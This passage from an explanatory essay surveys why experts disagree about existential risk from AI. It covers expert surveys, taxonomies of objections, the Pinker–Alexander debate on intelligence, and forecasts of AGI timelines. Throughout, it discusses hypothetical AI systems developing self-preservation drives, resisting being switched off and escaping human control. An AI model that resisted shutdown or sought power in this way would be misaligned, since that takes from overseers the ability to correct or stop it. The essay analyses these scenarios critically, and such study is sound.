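Gates asked about each step of the argument, so the answers concern those steps. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that instead used an open question, asking over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. It concludes that the existential threat was not their greatest worry. Some of them may have had no objection to the argument but worried more about something else.

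### Three ways to sort the objections

Stuart Russell sorted the objections into denial, deflection and instant solutions in "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", a chapter of *Human Compatible*. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the passage. Denial is the claim that the problem can't be real. Deflection is the claim that it is real but people shouldn't try to solve it, because it is insoluble, because other things matter more, or because it is better not to mention it. Instant solutions are proposals that begin "can't we just", such as putting the machine in a box. Most denials target premise 1 or 2, instant solutions mainly target premise 3, and deflection targets premise 5.

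Russell collected his examples from articles and conferences, so his view of which objections are common is an informed impression. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from the same chapter, he says that "We can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. Among the people he names and disagrees with, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, said that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to remove any serious risk. Kelly's point is about premise 1, LeCun's about premise 2 and Pinker's about premise 3.

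Russell classifies the objections, but he also takes a side in the debate. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes his remark that he has yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk, and his labels reflect that judgment. The reviewer in Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* admired his writing but complained that too many people write about superintelligence instead of more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice. In Russell's scheme, this complaint counts as deflection, which sounds like evasion. But the view that biased software is more urgent is a position on priorities, and calling it deflection does not answer it.

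Yampolskiy's own list is much longer, with about 35 objections in six classes. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a later survey with a similar title, draws on over a hundred sources and groups the objections under ten headings. It is the widest collection of the three, but it sorts objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and argues against every one, which leaves no place for an objection that is correct. The headings also overlap. For example, the objection that people could switch an AI off appears under both misplaced confidence in human control and "large assumptions of faith". Sorting objections by premise avoids deciding in advance who is right.

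| Objection | Premise it targets | Main heading in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman machines are impossible | 1 | "Something" is impossible |
| They are too far off to worry about | 1 and 5 | Time illusion |
| AI is only a tool | 2 | We will be in control |
| Greater intelligence brings better values | 2 | Assumptions of faith |
| People can always switch it off | 3 | Assumptions of faith |
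| Testing will catch the faults | 3 | We will be in control |
| Regulation will work as it did for other technologies | 3 | Using history to predict the future |
| A machine without a body can't do much harm | 4 | Negative anthropocentrism |
| Other problems matter more | 5 | Something else takes priority |
| The people giving the warnings are unqualified | none | Gatekeeping |

Few of these objections target premise 4, although people who fear superintelligent AI have a lot to explain there. People who reject an earlier premise may see no need to address premise 4. Yampolskiy also lists an objection that fits none of the rows, "Let the Smarter Beings Win". Someone with this view can accept that machines will replace humanity and think it a good thing.

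Both sides question their opponents' qualifications, an objection that doesn't address any premise. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject the idea that only people who build AI can judge its risks. They then suggest that experts in AI safety should assess AI researchers' claims about safety. The suggestion has some merit, because expertise in building a system is different from expertise in how it might fail. But it also leaves the final judgment to a field that people mostly enter because they are already worried.

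Only the third classification has been used to count opinions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) had Claude, Anthropic's language model, extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of Gates's interviews. Field then turned the top nine into agree-or-disagree statements and sorted them into "priority", "technical" and "other" with the help of Yampolskiy's scheme. Some of the nine are closer to replies than to objections, because Field wanted statements from both sides.

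### What 111 experts agreed with

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, one of the conferences Gates had used. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent worked on AI safety.

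The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research, possibly with other advanced abilities. That is a much higher bar than roughly matching people across many tasks. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the last three columns give each group's average.

| Statement | Premise | Agree | Safety | Academic | Industry |
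|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1 and 5 | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare that people should care about | none | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing approaches to machine learning can produce AGI | 1 | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2 | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
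| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | all | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 3 | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 2 and 3 | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 5 | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 5 | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

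None of the skeptical statements won a majority, while 77 percent said that researchers should be concerned. If 43 percent think the risks are overstated and 77 percent think researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must think both. They might believe that the problem is real but that some claims about it are exaggerated. Quoting only one of these percentages can make the experts sound alarmed or dismissive.

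The groups differ widely on some statements, but they are tiny. Every average for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, which implies that only seven of them rated the statements. The industry averages likewise fit a group of 14. Almost all the safety researchers rejected the off-switch statement, and the gap between the groups is wide enough that even seven people suggest a real difference. But seven is too few for an exact estimate, and they came largely from one fellowship.

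The answers about timing are probably the most outdated. Field published the results in early 2025, before AI produced the batches of mathematical research that Genewein and colleagues describe. Only 27 percent of respondents thought existing approaches could lead to a machine that outdoes the best scientists, and the same people might well answer differently today.

### The tool and the agent

Field noticed that people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals were also more likely to think the risks overstated and to trust that we could switch an AI off. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". People with the opposing view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", expect self-preservation to emerge and believe researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. They think of future AI as more like a new species than like other software.

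Some of these links are logical. A machine with no goals has no reason to resist being switched off, so anyone who rejects premise 2 can easily reject premise 3. Someone who expects machines to pursue goals of their own will naturally doubt that people could switch them off. The two views therefore differ on what kind of thing an advanced AI would be, and many of the narrower disputes follow from that difference.

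Field describes two distinct worldviews, but the evidence that experts divide into two camps is thin. The analysis connects statements whose correlation is at least 0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations that strong would also appear if experts' views were spread evenly between the two worldviews. The average answer on whether AIs will be mere tools was 3.06, almost the midpoint, and answers varied moderately. Many respondents probably hold parts of both worldviews or have no firm view.

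The pictures also leave out people who see AI as a tool and still fear it. This position has been part of the debate since 1960, when Norbert Wiener described a war machine that has no will of its own but could destroy the country it serves. Someone might also expect AI to have goals but not fear it, because they think people can shape those goals.

Respondents' opinions about the off switch correlated with their opinions about when to build AGI. Those who wanted it "soon" gave the switch an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it. Trust in the switch may make people more willing to build AGI, or people who want AGI may find reassuring claims easier to believe. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

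### Whether skepticism comes from unfamiliarity

Many of Field's respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and the same was true of 58 percent for "scalable oversight", ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Those who knew these ideas were less skeptical on some points. Only 15 percent of people familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

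The relationship between familiarity and skepticism is weak, which gives people worried about AI less reason to expect that explaining themselves better would win over many skeptics. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23. Squaring this gives the share of variation the two answers have in common, about 5 percent. The correlation with trust in the off switch is somewhat stronger, at −0.30, or 9 percent. Familiarity has almost no correlation with thinking researchers should be concerned (0.09), and no significant correlation with thinking AGI too far away.

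The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it and learn the vocabulary. The safety researchers know these terms from their jobs, and their answers on several statements are far from everyone else's. Field's correlations pool them with the other respondents, and in so small a sample even seven such people could produce much of the effect. The low response rate adds uncertainty, since people with strong views on either side may have been more willing to answer.

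Field's survey also found that respondents who knew more about technical concepts, such as Markov random fields (a specialised kind of statistical model), were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about, with a correlation of 0.28. A skeptic could infer that worry comes from not understanding machine learning. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, similarly said that people fill gaps in their knowledge with fear. But this inference treats a modest correlation as a cause, as does the one that suits the other side.

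Gates's interviews are another reason for doubt. Of the 55 researchers who accepted the argument about misaligned systems, 30 had not heard of AI alignment before. Those who had heard of it were only a little more likely to accept the argument. Evidently many experts find the basic case plausible without knowing the literature, while others know of the field and remain unconvinced.

Field also had each respondent rate the nine statements, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rate the statements again. Three of the texts were an excerpt from Russell on the problem of controlling AI, Bill Joy's warning from 2000, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, included for comparison, was a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents found the Russell excerpt the most convincing. Concern rose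 slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Field takes the small shifts as a sign that the two worldviews resist change, but the experiment was too weak to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading also doesn't make anyone familiar with a body of research. Gates's interviews appeared to have more influence. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 51 percent said five or six months later that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That figure is self-reported, has no comparison group, and doesn't show in which direction their beliefs moved.

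Some researchers may be unconcerned by default, rather than because they have a considered objection or haven't read the arguments. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many people in machine learning assume things will go well until overwhelming evidence shows otherwise. The author, who is among the concerned, offers this as an impression. If it is right, these researchers differ from the concerned mainly over which side has the burden of proof.

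Unfamiliarity with the literature probably explains part of the skepticism, though it explains some objections better than others. The literature has a standard reply to the objection that people could switch an AI off, so someone who learns that reply may well drop the objection. But it can't similarly settle how far away AGI is, and knowing the vocabulary made no clear difference to people's views on that question.

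### Whether the two camps still want the same things

In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post, that the people arguing about AI risk often gave the same advice. Skeptics kept repeating that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be foolish, and the leading figures among the concerned agreed with both points. Both camps wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem, without panic.

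LeCun, whom Alexander called probably the most vocal skeptic, said that people should think about an AI uprising and design precautions even if one was very unlikely and very distant. Eric Horvitz, who had convened the skeptical AAAI panel, thought that even a small chance justified some time and effort. Alexander was on the concerned side and picked quotations that showed agreement, but he acknowledged that the camps still differed over how soon to prepare. He traced this to disagreement about whether progress might suddenly become too fast for people to deal with problems as they arose.

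The agreement about research has largely lasted. Only 17 percent of Field's respondents thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But disagreement grew as the people worried about AI demanded more. In 2023 they asked governments to treat extinction as a global priority, a much larger demand than having a few bright people work on the problem. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the website fast.ai, accepted that recent advances might have raised the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity. It still rejected the demand, arguing that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent.

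Alexander's point about bans no longer holds. Yudkowsky and Soares, the Future of Life Institute and Senator Sanders have all called for a halt or a ban. Not everyone who worries about superintelligent AI supports such measures, but a skeptic who opposes a ban is now arguing against a position that some of the movement's best-known members hold.

Researchers may disagree less than the campaigns do. Field asked when people should build AGI, and the most common answer among both academics (40 percent) and safety researchers was "eventually, but not soon." Across the whole sample, 7 percent said never and 23 percent said as fast as possible, compared with 36 percent of industry respondents who said as fast as possible.

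## The objection that superhuman machines are impossible or far off

Premise 1 of the core argument is that people can build machines far more capable than themselves, perhaps soon. Some skeptics think the idea of such a machine is confused. Others expect someone to build one eventually, but not with current methods, or not soon enough to justify worrying now. Still others think even very capable AI will change the world slowly, as electricity did. Skeptics based these views partly on things AI could not do when they wrote, and AI has since done some of those things.

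### Pinker and Alexander on what "smarter" means

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker had expressed doubts about AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous" and set out four arguments. First, he argued that people worried about AI treat intelligence as a single scale of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and ends in omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

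Pinker had made the case at greater length four years earlier, in an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will produce "just better and better gadgets". In a second round, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker compared superintelligence to a superpower. He argued that anyone can imagine Superman and would recognise him, but that no single physiology gives a body flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and that scaling up steroids will not produce these powers.

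Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he argues, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will pass humans. He grants that progress will eventually level off, but sees no compelling reason for it to do so just below the human level.

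Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 Gary Marcus found that GPT-3 failed simple questions, such as how many trophies are on a table if there were two and someone adds another. Pinker doubted that bigger models would avoid such mistakes. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question, and Alexander writes that by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

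This counts more against Pinker's expectations about language models than against his view of intelligence. He had hedged the prediction and added that even a model without the blunders would not be approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is". But this defence makes his position less informative. If no achievement would count as progress towards general intelligence, denying that machines will have it doesn't rule out any particular ability.

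Other writers share Pinker's complaint. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, notes that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 expert definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed. He argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane also objects to a single scale. Pinker returned to the subject in a long essay in November. In a later satire, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) gave him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, and asked of Alexander's machine, "Smarter at what?"

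That is a good question, but it doesn't refute premise 1. Athletic ability has no agreed measure either, yet an Olympic decathlete would beat almost anyone at all ten events. In the same way, a machine could outdo people at programming, science, planning and persuasion without having more of any single substance. The definition Genewein and colleagues use requires neither such a substance nor omniscience. Pinker's objection does apply to people who infer from the word "superintelligent" that the machine could do some particular thing, such as talk anyone into anything, and don't explain how.

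### General factors in animals and AI models

Alexander's second reply is that abilities do rise together, in animals and machines as well as people. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called *g*, the general factor. To calculate it, a researcher rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, then finds the weighted combination of scores (with squared weights adding up to 1) that has the largest variance. That variance, divided by the number of tests, is the share of the total variance that the general factor explains. The share would be 20 percent for five unrelated tests and 100 percent for five tests that always agreed.

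Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says the share in people is typically 40 to 60 percent. The evidence from other animals is more mixed than Alexander suggests. He cites studies of rats, primates and birds, and says they all confirm that some species are smarter than others across the board. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports a general factor in mice and in most birds tested, but not in song sparrows. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, review two large comparisons of primates that found a strong general factor, and others that found none, including one of chimpanzees. In their own analysis of seven primate species on 17 tasks, general differences between species explained performance no better than the species' particular strengths in memory, self-control and other domains did. They also warn that researchers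 can inflate a general factor by choosing tasks that are too alike. The tests given to mice, for example, were basically all spatial.

The pattern is stronger for AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks, which are standard tests of model ability, and found that one factor explained most of the differences. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac with a similar result.

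| Source | What it compares | Share explained by one general factor |
|---|---|---|
| *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* | individual mice | 38–43% |
| Amici and colleagues, on Deaner's study | 24 primate genera | about 85% |
| Amici and colleagues, on Reader's study | 62 primate species | over 65% |
| Amici and colleagues, own analysis | 7 primate species | 17% |
| *Quantifying construct validity*, on Ilić and Gignac | language models | 66% |
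| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 language models | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 language models | 90% |

Alexander is therefore right that a general factor is not unique to humans. But as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains, *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any one member is. Krakauer's population includes early models that are bad at everything and late models that are good at everything. That mix alone would produce a strong general factor. The models also learn from overlapping data, and their makers train them with the benchmarks in mind.

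Krakauer also found that the factor weakened. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the differences among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason step by step. Some of the later models were much better at hard mathematics without a matching gain in general knowledge. The later group contains only four models, so the fall may not be real. If it is real, the later results fit Pinker's picture of many separate abilities a little better.

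Pinker accepts that *g* exists in people but called it "completely irrelevant to AI" in 2022. He compared it to the overall score in a pentathlon, which doesn't explain how bodies work, and asked what the IQ of AlphaGo would be. That question is meaningless for a program that only plays Go, but language models all take the same wide range of tests, and each generation has improved on nearly all of them. A forecaster can observe this without understanding the mechanism. The correlations are evidence that progress has been broad so far, though they can't establish that it will continue past the human level. Hanania, in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, suggests that people who spent years defending *g* against bad objections may have become too ready to place all species and machines on one scale.

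### Experiments and the intelligence explosion

Pinker's point about experiment has held up better than his doubts about language models. It came up in 2022 because Aaronson had described an AI that anyone would call superintelligent. It says whatever Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. If the mind is a kind of computation, such an AI is possible in principle, since a computer could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson then added thousands of sped-up copies of other geniuses, all working together. He argued that whether anyone can build this is an engineering question, not a philosophical one.

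Pinker replied, "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". He argued that Einstein was wrong about many things, and that a faster Einstein would also have made mistakes faster. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold increase in speed barely helps a blind search. Faster thinking also wouldn't shorten particle accelerator experiments or clinical trials.

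The first part of this misses Aaronson's example, as Aaronson pointed out, because a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding the right theory without searching blindly. The part about experiments is correct, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much it matters. Suppose that a share *w* of research time goes on waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking, and that AI makes the thinking *S* times faster. Research as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

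1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*S*)

If experiments take up 10 percent of research time and thinking becomes a thousand times faster, research speeds up about tenfold. If experiments take up half the time, research speed only doubles. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a century of science into a decade. Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments scientists need, which this calculation leaves out. Mathematics needs almost no experiments, which may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly there.

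Aaronson also asked why the human brain should be anywhere near the limit of possible intelligence. The birth canal and the body's energy supply limited its size, and evolution did not select it for number theory. Even if intelligence has limits, as Pinker argues, they could be far above the human level.

Experiments matter just as much to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether each step takes less time than the last. Suppose AI doubles in research ability in 12 months. If every later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before, all the doublings together take 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so progress accelerates until it reaches a physical limit. If every doubling instead takes 25 percent longer than the last, progress continues but keeps slowing. Acceleration requires better AI to speed up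 research by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. AI research depends on experiments that need scarce computer chips, so thinking faster would not remove every delay. But a test of a new training method may take hours or weeks, while a clinical trial takes years, so experiments probably delay AI research less than they delay medicine. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a skeptical talk, compares the idea of an intelligence explosion to physicists' worry in 1945 that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists could rule that out with some confidence because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, but there are no comparable laws of intelligence. This is a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that an explosion will or won't happen.

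### Whether current methods can get there

Many experts who accept that superhuman AI is possible think today's methods won't produce it. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Seventy-six percent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

Yann LeCun has given the most explicit argument for this view. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a small chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and the errors are independent, then an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)^*n* chance of being right. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never is. LeCun concluded that such models are a dead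 end, and that human-level AI will need systems that learn how the physical world works. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds such systems.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and irrecoverable, and those assumptions don't fit current models very well. Newer models often notice a mistake and go back, and they can run the programs they write to see whether they work. LeCun also predicted, in a January 2022 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object.

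In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, Marcus argued that larger networks would keep making foolish mistakes unless developers combined them with systems that manipulate symbols according to rules, as ordinary computer programs do. A post on New Savanna describes his satisfaction when Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, later said that the "scaling laws", by which models improve with size and data, are only observed patterns that might not last. Another common worry was that developers would run out of training text. *Will scaling work* gives the optimists' answer, that models seem to need so much text mainly because most of it is junk and because predicting the next word is a poor way to learn useful tasks.

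In 2026 the models did things that are hard to square with a wall:

- In mathematics, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported.
- In physics, Chandra and colleagues found in *TheoPhysEval* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations. Several answers that they first marked wrong turned out to be right.
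- In software, METR estimates how long a task can be, in hours of an expert's work, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the best result at an hour and a half on 20 April and just over three hours on 8 May, after METR had tested Anthropic's Mythos.

In 2022, Aaronson said that one thing to watch for by 2030 was whether AI could produce original mathematical proofs. Models have now produced such proofs, so the claim that language models can only rearrange what they have read is no longer tenable.

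It is harder to judge whether the survey's 76 percent were right, because "scaling up current approaches" is ambiguous. If it meant only making the models of 2024 bigger, they may have been right. Developers have since added training in step-by-step reasoning, more computing time for each answer, and tools such as calculators and proof checkers. Marcus regards the use of such tools as support for his own proposal. But being right about this would give skeptics little reassurance, since developers found the missing pieces within a few years and may find more.

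There is still a serious case that the current approach will fall short. Mathematics and programming are unusually easy to train for because a proof checker or a test suite can immediately show whether a model has succeeded. Feedback on running a hospital or negotiating a treaty is slow and ambiguous. Even in mathematics, most attempts failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on fewer than one in ten. That is a very high rate for open problems, but it does not amount to mastery of mathematics, much less of other fields.

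### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different kind of skepticism in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world, but over decades and under human direction. They don't predict that progress in AI will stop.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and industries reorganise around them. AI methods may improve very fast, but economic effects come mostly from the last stage, which depends on how fast people and institutions change. Factories gained little when owners first replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners redesigned the buildings, the flow of work and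 the training of staff.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. One of the essay's examples is a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already knew. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

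Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power addresses the core argument more directly. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed since the Stone Age, but human power has grown enormously through tools, knowledge and organisations. They therefore think it is misleading to rank AI above an unaided human in intelligence, because the people it would have to outdo will have AI tools of their own. They also expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where machines are now far better than people. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because chance and human stubbornness limit what anyone can achieve. Even a machine that excels at its work gains power over the world only if people give it access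 or fail to keep it out, which is a question for premise 3.

One of the fullest replies is *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 post by Alexander for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He argued that people had taken up chatbots unusually fast, even in cautious professions such as medicine. More importantly, he argued, an intelligence explosion would not have to wait for hospitals or factories to change. It could happen inside an AI company that uses its own models for research, and such companies adopt their own tools immediately.

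The comparison with electricity becomes weaker as AI becomes more capable. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but an AI that could do any office job could fill an existing post without anyone redesigning the office, and could also plan the redesign. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. In late 2025 they and several members of the AI Futures Project published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that a strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be one. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether and when such a system will arrive.

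So far adoption looks fairly normal. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures. That same year, models were proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Specialists are divided about the longer run. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in the eighth wave of its regular Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be a "technology of the century", like electricity, and another 35 percent chance that it would be something bigger, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans.

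Slow adoption is good evidence against a sudden change in the whole economy. It is weaker evidence against loss of control, because a dangerous system would only have to be in a few important places.

### Whether it is too early to worry

Like Good and Vinge, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected superhuman machines too soon. He wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A skeptic can reasonably ask why the latest forecasts deserve more trust.

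One answer is that experts have also underestimated technological progress. In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too slow than too fast. When the LEAP survey opened, experts expected the best score on METR's 80 percent measure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos came within twenty minutes of that before the survey closed.

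LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be on sale, must outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks, and must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of predicting world events, also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

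The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Earlier, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only even odds of such AI arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. The main evidence for these forecasts was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

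The two forecasts differ for several reasons besides disagreement about the technology. LEAP asked about every kind of office work and set a price limit, while replacing AI researchers requires excellence in one field. LEAP's panel also answered before the autumn's results. The AI Futures Project is a small group whose members already expected rapid change, whereas LEAP's panel is broader. Neither forecast is a neutral measurement, but giving some weight to both means treating arrival within a few years and arrival after 2050 as real possibilities.

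In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) made fun of an earlier forecast by the same group. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that Alexander co-wrote, gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and Pinker noted on 23 November that 2027 was about six weeks away. In the version of the scenario that ends in extinction, people do not die until 2030. The most likely year can also come well before the median, the date by which an event has an even chance of happening, and Pinker acknowledges that the group's medians were later. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will count against the group's November forecast far more than against the original one.

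Russell argues that, even if the slower forecasters are right, when to start work on a danger depends on how long the solution will take as well as on how far off the danger is. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting until the forty-ninth. LEAP's medians give a rough idea of how waiting affects the risk from AI. Multiplying the 80 percent by the 25 percent gives about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039. If making it safe takes 13 years of work, people who start in 2026 have about a one in five chance of finishing too late. If they start ten years later, the chance rises to nearly 40 percent. The 13 years are only an illustration, and AGI that arrives before the work is finished need not end in disaster, but waiting makes finishing too late more likely even if the fastest forecasts are wrong.

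The best reply is that work done too early may be wasted, because nobody knows what the dangerous machine will be like. This was a fair criticism in 2015, when much of the theory was about agents with a single fixed goal. Companies went on to build systems that learned from human writing instead. The criticism is weaker now because researchers can experiment on models that already write proofs and large programs, although a superintelligence might differ from these models as much as they differ from the agents in the older theory.

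## The objection that a superhuman machine would have no reason to harm people

Some skeptics accept that machines will outdo people at almost everything but see no danger in it, because the ability to do harm doesn't give a machine a reason to do it. They reject premise 2 of the core argument, that such machines may pursue goals that conflict with ours. More than a third of the experts in Field's survey expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own. Other skeptics think a superhuman machine would have goals but would be wise enough to choose good ones.

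### Whether intelligence brings a drive for power

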